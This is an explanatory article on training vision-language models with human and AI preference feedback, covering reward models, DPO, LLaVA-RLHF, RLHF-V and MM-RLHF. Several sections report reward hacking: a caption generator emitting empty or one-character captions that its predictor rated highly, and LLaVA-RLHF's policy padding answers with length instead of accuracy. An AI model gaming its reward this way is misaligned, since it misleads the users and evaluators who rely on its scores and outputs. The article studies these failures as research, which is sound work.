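# Training vision-language models with human and AI feedback: where the feedback comes from and how it fails

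## What is a vision-language model, and what does preference feedback add to its training?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can upload a photograph and ask what is happening in it, or a scanned invoice and ask for the total. Researchers also call these models LVLMs, LMMs or MLLMs. The best-known fault of VLMs is hallucination, which means stating something the image does not support, such as mentioning a dog when the picture shows an empty street. The fault has persisted through several generations of models, and *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) still described VLMs as prone to it whenever the right answer depends on subtle visual details.

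Preference feedback is one of the main remedies. A person or an AI model compares several answers to the same question about an image, and developers train the VLM on the comparisons. The method comes from text-only chatbots. It is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model makes them.

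### The parts of a VLM

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize what each patch looks like. A connector, also called a projector or merger, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

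Alibaba's openly released Qwen3-VL family is a typical recent example. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token. In the largest version, the encoder has only roughly 400 million parameters, while the model it feeds has 235 billion in total.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the generation before Qwen3-VL, the patch vectors pass from the connector into the language model's context like the embeddings of any other tokens. Qwen3-VL also adds visual features directly to the first three layers of the language model. The model can therefore base each new word on the image, the question, or the words already written, but the design doesn't require it to use the image.

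### Pretraining and demonstrations

Training starts with an existing encoder and language model, so the first step is to connect them. Qwen3-VL's developers froze both and trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. They then unfroze everything and trained on about 2.1 trillion more tokens of mixed text, images and video. LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that much of the research in this field relies on, was trained in the same order on a far smaller scale.

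Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Its data are demonstrations: an image, an instruction, and a response for the model to imitate. The Qwen Team used about 1.2 million of them, a third of which were text only. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the one *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives for this stage. For an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a target response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

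$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, I, x)$$

This loss penalizes the model for every token of the demonstration to which it gave a low probability. Training for many VLMs used to stop at this point. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) observed that leading multimodal models had rarely gone through a rigorous preference stage. Qwen3-VL, released later that year, did go on to reinforcement learning.

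### How researchers count hallucinations

The oldest measure still in regular use is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It works on photographs from COCO, a public collection in which annotators have marked objects of 80 kinds. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to those 80 kinds ("player" becomes "person"), and checks them against the objects that annotators marked in the image or mentioned in their own captions. This yields two rates:

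- **CHAIR_i** is the number of wrong object mentions divided by all object mentions.
- **CHAIR_s** is the number of captions with at least one wrong object divided by all captions.

In one example, a model described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench that wasn't there. One of the three objects in the caption was wrong, so the caption scored 0.33 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

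The captioning models of 2018 wrote single sentences, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions contained an invented object. Evaluators now ask for detailed descriptions, and the "s" score refers to the whole description. The protocol that *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows allows up to 512 tokens. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 49.0% of LLaVA-1.5's detailed descriptions, with 14.3% of all object mentions wrong. Longer text leaves more room for mistakes, so the figures from the two periods are not comparable.

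The POPE benchmark asks yes/no questions, such as whether there is a clock in the image, about both present and absent objects. Researchers report accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and F1, which combines precision and recall. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a precision of 93.8%, a recall of 79.6% and an F1 of 86.1% for a 7-billion-parameter baseline. The model seldom answered "yes" for an absent object, but it answered "no" for about one in five present objects.

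A model can answer correctly when probed about individual objects and still describe images badly. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images and then asked the same model about each object it had invented. Deleting the objects whose presence it now denied cut the share of faulty descriptions from 49.0% to 36.0%. This somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the researchers asked only about objects they already knew to be wrong and so did not count how many real objects the same check would have removed. Still, the result shows that much of the invention happens while the model is writing, even when it can answer correctly about the object in isolation.

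### Why demonstrations are not enough

The SFT loss treats every word of a demonstration as a correct target. Suppose a caption mentions a floor lamp that is too small and dimly lit for the model's encoder to register. Training still raises the probability of "floor lamp". The visual tokens contain no trace of the lamp, so the model learns to guess that there is one from the surrounding words and the general look of the room, because living rooms with sofas often have lamps.

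Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on between 2,500 and 10,000 detailed descriptions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On POPE, which uses yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had an F1 score of 88.91%, and LLaVA-1.5 had 85.87% before fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned version scored below 85.87%, and training on more descriptions lowered the score further. The drop could be partly due to training only on long descriptions and then testing on yes/no questions, so this experiment alone does not establish the cause.

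*ReflectCAP* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Fine-tuning two newer models on 9,647 detailed captions written by people substantially lowered their factual accuracy. Replacing those captions with machine-made ones, intended to describe only what the models could perceive, preserved accuracy and improved coverage. The images were the same in both cases, which suggests that the captions caused the drop. Even an accurate caption written by a person can harm a model that cannot perceive what the caption describes.

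Demonstrations also contain no labeled mistakes. Raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of the alternatives, but the loss does not distinguish a harmless paraphrase from a false statement. Demonstrations usually don't show when to admit uncertainty, either. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), which discusses text models, argues that conventional SFT forces a model to answer every prompt, so it tends to fabricate answers to questions beyond its knowledge. The style of demonstrations may also be a problem. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that captions written by GPT-4 follow fixed templates, which teach a model to continue familiar word patterns and rely less on the image.

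### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair supplies the missing contrast between a better response (chosen) and a worse one (rejected) to the same image and question. For a photograph of a stove, the chosen response might be "A kettle stands on the stove" and the rejected one "A kettle stands on the stove beside a bowl of oranges." If the photograph shows no oranges, the two responses differ almost only in that error.

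A reward model turns many such judgments into a score. Developers usually take an already fine-tuned model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, $r(I, x, y)$, for a response $y$. To fit that number to comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends on the difference between their scores:

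$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the implied preference probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because only the difference counts. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparing scores across different images can mislead.

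### Training against the reward

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(I, x, y)\big) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

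The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a constraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The traditional algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which requires sampling repeatedly from the policy and keeping several large models in memory.

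Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary when preference pairs are available. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid I, x) = \frac{1}{Z(I, x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, x) \, e^{\,r(I, x, y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

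$$r(I, x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, x)} + \beta \log Z(I, x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair share the same image and question, hence the same $Z$. It cancels. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that contains no reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid I, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid I, x)}\right)$$

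Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the adjustments are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

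Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in the text-only work *DeepSeekMath* (2024), still uses reinforcement learning but is simpler than PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the normal reward for a given question. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two responses more likely. If all four responses earn the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal. The original formula can also favor longer responses. *OR Else* (2026) notes this bias and a later correction.

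PPO and GRPO learn from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of response pairs, which may come from an earlier version of the model or from other models. Experiments in DeepSeekMath suggest that this difference matters more as training goes on. DeepSeekMath fine-tuned a small math model on its own correct answers and found that fresh and old samples worked about equally well at first, but fresh samples worked clearly better later.

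### Where the feedback comes from

These formulas leave open who decides which response is better. It can be people, as in LLaVA-RLHF, the first system to extend RLHF to images, or another model, often a larger one. The model in training can also grade its own responses, as in SIMA, a method that Yu and colleagues describe. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) calls human feedback the gold standard but stresses its cost and the disagreements among annotators. Feedback from models is cheap and consistent, but it passes on the biases of the model that provides it.

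Rule-based rewards use a program, rather than a judge of quality, to check the model's answer. If the question is how many chairs are in the picture and the correct answer is four, the program can extract the model's final answer and award 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The Qwen Team used such rewards partly to correct false assumptions that the model had learned from demonstrations during SFT, choosing counter-intuitive counting problems and difficult clock faces to trigger those assumptions. A fixed rule gives the policy less to exploit than a learned score does, but it checks only the final answer, so a response can reach "four" after describing a table that does not exist. Open-ended tasks, such as describing a room, have no single correct answer to check, so for these the Qwen Team added rewards from other models, which scored each response against a reference answer.

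## How was RLHF first carried over from text to images?

In September 2023, Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced LLaVA-RLHF in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They applied the procedure developers already used for text chatbots to the open model LLaVA. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations, collected human comparisons, fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained against its scores with PPO. To their knowledge, this was the first successful use of RLHF on a general-purpose VLM. Their main difficulty was that the reward model sometimes failed to detect from the image that a description was false.

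### Two forerunners

Reinforcement learning from human ratings of image captions is older than LLaVA-RLHF. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) used about 130,000 machine-written captions, each judged good or bad by ten people. They trained a model to predict these ratings, then trained the caption generator to raise the predicted rating. When they weighted this goal heavily, the generator ended up producing the same malformed caption for every image, such as an empty string or a lone period. The predictor, whose training data contained nothing like these captions, rated them above 0.9 out of 1. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

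Sharma and colleagues got better results when they dropped the predictor and rewarded only captions that people had rated. The share of favorable human judgments rose from 66.2% to 68.4%. But this method lets the generator learn only from captions already in the collection.

One month before LLaVA-RLHF, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, trained reward models on 16,000 image descriptions in which annotators had marked the accurate and inaccurate passages. They had the VLM InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one with the highest reward score. This raised the truthful share of the descriptive text from 71% to 87%. The method doesn't change the VLM itself, and it is too slow for everyday use because the VLM must write 64 answers for each one delivered.

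Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that one of their reward models gave very high scores to subjective commentary, such as remarks on the vibrancy of urban life. They suspected that harmless commentary is easier to recognize than a correct description, and they switched to a reward model that treated commentary as a separate class. A policy trained against the first model might well have learned to comment on pictures instead of describing them.

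### The training of LLaVA-RLHF

**Supervised fine-tuning.** A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's original demonstration conversations from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. Some of the conversations did not match their images. Sun and colleagues kept 98,000 of the original conversations and added about 122,000 examples from human-annotated collections: 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions. They named the resulting model LLaVA-SFT+.

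LLaVA-SFT+ wrote new versions of the last response in 10,000 of the 60,000 conversations held back for the later stages. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared these versions in pairs. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000.

On the form, workers first chose which response had fewer hallucinations, given the image. They chose which was more helpful or less incorrect only if they called the first comparison a tie. A plain, accurate answer was therefore supposed to beat a more detailed one that included something invented.

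One worked example in the crowdworkers' guidance, about a sleeping cat, contradicts itself. Response 1 is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation below the label, Response 1 misplaces the cat's paws and Response 2 is accurate. The error may exist only in the published version, but if the crowdworkers saw it too, the example showed them the opposite of the rule it was meant to illustrate.

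Sun and colleagues built the reward model from the supervised model in the usual way and trained it on the 10,000 comparisons. Both questions on the form fed into one score, so the reward model couldn't distinguish a win on accuracy from a win on helpfulness. They left a separate honesty score for future work.

Sun and colleagues then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using PPO, on 50,000 of the held-back conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They used only the opening question from each conversation, because later turns could contain GPT-4's mistakes. They made four passes over this data, in about 500 updates, with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) to limit drift from LLaVA-SFT+. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the main weights fixed, to fit the policy, a copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the critic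 on one GPU.

### Why images made it harder

In a text chatbot, the reward model and the policy process the same words, which language models do well. With an image, both models must also interpret the picture, and they can fail at this in the same way. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model began as a copy of a supervised VLM, including its image encoder, connector and learned associations about what usually appears in a scene. Suppose the policy describes a floor lamp in the corner of an ordinary living room where there is none. The reward model encodes that corner just as poorly and also associates living rooms with lamps, so it rates the invented lamp as plausible.

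Human labels only partly solve this. A crowdworker can see that there is no lamp and will mark the response as worse. But the reward model can learn to penalize the error only if its visual tokens differ between rooms with lamps and rooms without. If they don't, it can still fit the label using another difference between the two responses, such as tone or length.

In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues observed that the reward model missed hallucinations in the policy's responses, but they did not report how often. Developers of text models usually respond to such failures by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs. Sun and colleagues considered this expensive and doubted that more labels would much improve a reward model whose weakness was its vision. Instead, for the 7B policy they used a reward model built from the 13B version of LLaVA-SFT+, which has a larger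 language model and takes in images at 336 by 336 pixels rather than 256 by 256. They also gave the reward model written facts about each image.

### What each change did

An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. This one keeps the 7B policy and its supervised training data fixed:

| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE (F1) |
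|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality. GPT-4 grades the model's answers alongside reference answers from text-only GPT-4, and a score of 100 means the two sets received equal grades. Sun and colleagues created MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination. It has 96 questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 using a human-written reference answer. Other researchers have since questioned this scoring. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general visual ability.

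Moving from the 7B to the 13B reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points but did not improve the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues concluded that the policy had exploited the reward model by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Their ablation does not list response lengths, so this explanation rests on what they observed in the outputs. It is plausible because longer answers tend to look more helpful, though they usually contain more hallucinations, as *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) found in later models. Excess length is the first documented form of reward hacking in RLHF for general-purpose VLMs.

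The finished model still had this tendency. When asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA-SFT+ answered that it was the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added two more sentences about the sign, the people and the suitcases. Sun and colleagues presented the longer answer as more helpful, but their own reference answer gives only "an airport in Houston", based on a welcome slogan. *RLHF-V* (2023), which introduced a competing method, describes LLaVA-RLHF as engaging but prone to long and less relevant additions.

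### Captions, answer keys and a length penalty

The last row of the table combines three remedies.

The first, factual augmentation, gives the reward model human-written text about the image. This text consists of annotators' five captions for a COCO photograph, or three short explanations of the answer for a multiple-choice question. The reward model receives it both when it is trained on the 10,000 comparisons and when it scores the policy. The policy never receives this text, so the finished VLM needs no captions when people use it.

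The reward model can then catch some errors by comparing the response with the captions, without examining the image. For example, it can detect a conflict if a response mentions a dog and all five captions describe an empty street. But this works only for training images that already have such text, and captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Five people describing a kitchen may all skip the magnet on the refrigerator, in which case the captions can't be used to check whether the policy describes the magnet correctly. A reward model that relies heavily on captions could also push the policy toward mentioning only what captions usually mention.

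The second remedy was a simple rule that gave the policy 2 extra points for choosing the correct answer when a question had a known answer, either yes or no or one of four options, and none otherwise. Length and style cannot influence this part of the reward. But the rule covered only 22,000 of the 72,000 training questions, and it cannot check open-ended descriptions.

The third adjusts the reward for length, by an amount that depends on the kind of question:

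$$\text{length term} = c \times \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{896}$$

The coefficient $c$ was −40 for requests for a detailed description, −10 for general questions and +2.5 for questions that called for complex reasoning. A 300-token response therefore lost 13.4 points if it was a detailed description and 3.3 if it answered a general question, but gained 0.8 if it answered a reasoning question. Responses that broke off before the end lost 8 points.

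The length term penalizes true and false sentences equally. Its signs fit the pattern of the results. On the reasoning questions in LLaVA-Bench, the 7B model's score rose 14.5 points over LLaVA-SFT+, from 95.0 to 109.5, while on conversation and detailed description it rose by a little over 4. The 13B model showed the same imbalance. Better reasoning could explain this, but so could the length bonus combined with GPT-4's tendency to favor wordy answers, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

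The ablation introduced the captions, the answer bonus and the length term all at once, so it cannot show which of them raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.8 to 2.1. Sun and colleagues point out that short or evasive answers can do well on that benchmark, so the length term alone might account for a good part of the gain.

### Did hallucination go down?

The MMHal-Bench score combines accuracy and informativeness. An answer with a hallucination gets 0 if it is uninformative and 2 if it is very informative, and only answers without hallucinations get 3 or more. A model can therefore raise its average by giving more informative answers, even if it hallucinates just as often.

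The detailed results suggest that this happened. At 7B, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 1.76 to 2.05, while the share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%. At 13B, the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55% to 57%. With 96 questions, the increases in hallucination amount to one or two answers, too few to show that RLHF made it worse. The clear reduction came earlier, when better demonstrations lowered the share from the original LLaVA's 76% to 67% at 7B, and from 84% to 55% at 13B.

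A later retest was also unfavorable to LLaVA-RLHF. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, ran the released models on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object labels. The 7B LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 46.6% of its descriptions, against 34.7% for the 7B LLaVA-1.5, a newer supervised model with no preference training. Sun and colleagues had started from a different model, not LLaVA-1.5, so the gap does not measure the effect of RLHF.

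Sun and colleagues also tried using their improved reward model without reinforcement learning. They used it to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's demonstrations and fine-tuned a model on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores stayed between 81.2 and 81.8, close to the original LLaVA's 81.0, and scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. They suggested that this might be because filtered demonstrations still never show the model its own mistakes, or because the reward model was too weak to pick out the good demonstrations.

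### Side effects on general ability

After factually augmented RLHF, the 7B model's MMBench score fell from 52.1 to 51.4, while the 13B model's rose from 57.5 to 60.1. Sun and colleagues compared the drop to the "alignment tax", a term from text research for the general ability a model loses in preference training, and expected larger models to avoid it. Two model sizes are weak evidence for this, especially since the 13B model also received higher-resolution images.

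In the ablation, plain RLHF with the 13B reward model lowered the 7B policy's MMBench score by 3.2 points, and the augmented version recovered 2.5 of them. The bonus for correct multiple-choice answers is a likely reason for the recovery, since MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

On POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether objects are in a picture, the 7B model became less likely after reinforcement learning to say that an object was present, even when it was. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, and F1 fell by about one point at both model sizes. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.8% on questions about randomly chosen absent objects. It rose by half a point or less on the two harder sets, which ask about objects that are common or that usually appear alongside those in the picture.

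### How the recipe has changed since

Most later projects replaced PPO and its reward model with DPO, in part because of cost and the problems with reward models in LLaVA-RLHF. *DA-DPO* (2026) still cites LLaVA-RLHF for the view that reward models in multimodal training are vulnerable to reward hacking. The original evidence is narrower and concerns only reward models fitted to 10,000 comparisons. The policy exploited one of these models until extra information partly repaired it.

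*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compared the approaches on a single model, LLaVA 1.6-7B. The policy's responses collapsed during reinforcement learning when the reward model was trained on POVID, a dataset in which GPT-4V had inserted errors into good answers. Training remained stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback, a larger and more varied dataset of ranked responses. Even then, neither PPO nor RLOO, a simpler related algorithm, reliably beat DPO.

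Giving up PPO for DPO had a drawback that took longer to recognize, which is that DPO can train on pairs of responses the policy would never have written. Yang and colleagues explain that DPO's loss depends on how much more likely a response has become relative to the starting model. If the probability of a corrected answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the loss treats this as a thousandfold improvement, and training then raises the probability less strongly, even though the model still almost never writes that answer.

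The remedy adds a step before DPO. GPT-4V makes small corrections to the model's own responses, and ordinary fine-tuning on these corrections and on reference answers makes the model more likely to produce them. DPO then starts from the fine-tuned model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 23.2% with the fine-tuning step alone, 22.6% with DPO alone, and 11.6% with both. The share of objects in the images that the model mentioned also fell, from 51.6% to 47.9%.

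The models used as judges have also become larger. Amirloo and colleagues used two LLaVA 1.6 models to pick the better response in pairs built from human corrections. The 7B model agreed with the human choice 81.9% of the time, and the 34B model 93.9%. In LLaVA-RLHF, though, a larger reward model improved general answer quality but did not change the hallucination score, so size alone may not be enough to reduce hallucination.

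Ideas similar to the written facts and the answer bonus are also still in use, although PPO is no longer dominant. Qwen3-VL's training uses rule-based checks and reference answers for much the same purposes.

Some developers now leave images out of the preference stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a multimodal model in two sizes that goes through reinforcement learning and then preference training. The 70B version trains with DPO on stored pairs and then with online DPO, which replaces the stored responses with new ones from the model. The 8B version uses only online DPO. All the preference data in both stages are text.

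## What can human annotators provide, and what limits them?

For LLaVA-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between whole responses. This method collects feedback quickly, but it does not record why they rejected a response.

In the earlier example, a model described a stove and invented a bowl of oranges. An annotator who ranks responses marks another description as better. One who corrects responses deletes the words about the oranges, and the edited text becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. One who scores by criterion gives a low mark for accuracy, perhaps a higher one for helpfulness, and notes that the model invented the oranges.

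Rankings suit any kind of response, but when both responses are wrong, the preferred one may only be less bad. Corrections supply a better answer, but they work better for factual errors than for dull or badly organized responses. Scores with written reasons record the most information and take the longest. Developers also combine these forms. Annotators for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL rated responses on a five-point scale and also picked the one that needed the least editing, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

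### Correcting the wrong words

The best-known system built on corrections is *RLHF-V*, from 2023. Its developers described the difference between a preferred response and an inferior one as the sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what people actually value, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features such as a particular word that happen to be more common in preferred responses but did not cause the preference. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways of wording the same content. Learning $Y_s$ leads a model toward reward hacking. $Y_n$ makes $Y_p$ harder to find, so training needs more data, but it does not mislead the model. The equation is a conceptual description of preference data, and the developers did not measure its three parts.

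Two responses written separately differ in all three ways. If an annotator only removes the oranges, the rest of the text stays the same, and most of the bias and noise should cancel out. The developers' claim that corrections exclude both is probably too strong, because annotators have their own habits. If they usually shorten the responses they correct, a model can learn to prefer shorter text.

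A VLM called Muffin answered 1,400 prompts, and annotators rewrote the parts of its answers that did not match the images. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes such as color. The rest concerned actions and other errors.

Ordinary DPO gives every token in a response the same weight, including the many tokens that are identical in both versions. *RLHF-V* instead gives extra weight to the corrected ones. If $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $E$ the set of edited tokens, the log-probability of a response becomes

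$$\log \pi(y \mid I, x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in U} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, x) + \gamma \sum_{t \in E} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, x)\right]$$

where $N = |U| + \gamma |E|$. The developers set $\gamma$ to 5. In a response of 60 tokens with 10 edited ones, $N$ is 100, and the edited tokens account for half of the total weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into a weighted average, which stops longer responses from getting larger totals. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

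### How much the corrections helped

The abstract of *RLHF-V* reports that 1,400 corrections cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%. The figure is a relative reduction and covers only errors about objects. It comes from a test of 146 questions in which people marked the errors in each response:

| Version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
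| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| Full method | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| Full method, ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| Full method, images randomly cropped | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% |

The share of responses with any error fell by about a quarter, but more than half of the responses still contained one. The corrections account for only part of this improvement, because separately fine-tuning the model on VQAv2, a collection of short human answers to questions about images, achieved half of the reduction by itself. The VQAv2 fine-tuning did not reduce object errors, however, so the improvement there seems to come from the corrections.

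The special weighting made little difference. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections left errors in 57.5% of responses, compared with 55.5% with the weighting, a gap of about three responses out of 146. Random cropping, a common way to vary training images, did more harm, probably because it can cut out an object that the text mentions.

Muffin's hallucination rate kept falling as the developers added corrections, up to the full 1,400. Training it on 200 corrections worked about as well as training it on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. The developers credit the form of the feedback, but the corrections were also edits of Muffin's own responses, while another model had written the responses in the LLaVA-RLHF data. When the developers used their corrections to train LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. A good part of the efficiency may therefore come from correcting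 a model's own mistakes.

The developers also fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger VLM. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of responses with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. Corrections usually stay closer to what the model can perceive, but they carry the same risk when they add a detail it cannot make out, such as the time on a clock.

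### Ranking, scoring and explaining

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, collected feedback on a much larger scale. They began with more than 10 million questions from existing datasets, grouped the images by similarity, and sampled from every group to keep about 30,000 varied questions. These include roughly 24,000 questions about images, 4,000 about videos and 2,000 that test safety. Strong models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the responses.

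More than 50 annotators, supervised by eight specialists, worked for two months. They scored each response on five-point scales for visual faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics, and briefly explained each score. They then ranked all the responses to a question and explained the ranking. Annotating a question that called for a long answer took more than eight minutes on average according to the main text, or six according to the appendix. Any two responses to the same question formed a preference pair if their ranks differed, which gave about 120,000 pairs.

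Ties would normally produce no pairs, so the annotators created a contrast. If all the responses were equally bad, they wrote a correct answer, and if all were equally good, they inserted errors into one. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* warns that pairs made by inserting errors often generalize poorly, because the reward model learns to recognize the traces of editing. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their pairs came from ties, so the size of the problem in their data is unknown.

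### A reward model that writes a critique first

An ordinary reward model learns only from the ranking and ignores the written reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a critique $z$ of a response and then score the response in light of it. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{critique}} + L_{\text{score}}, \qquad L_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I, x, y_c, z_c) - r(I, x, y_r, z_r)\big)$$

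$L_{\text{critique}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, with the critique as the target text. $L_{\text{score}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the score also depends on the critique. During training, the scoring part receives the reference critiques so that early mistakes in the model's own critiques do not disrupt it. After training, it uses the critiques the model writes.

The annotators' reasons were accurate but short, and they made only a modest difference as training targets. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand them. They tested each version on 170 pairs from their own dataset:

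| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 74% | 50% |
| Reward model trained on rankings only | 75% | 50% |
| Trained with the annotators' reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained with reasons expanded by GPT-4o | 85% | 67% |
| The same model, given the reference critiques when scoring | 93% | 87% |

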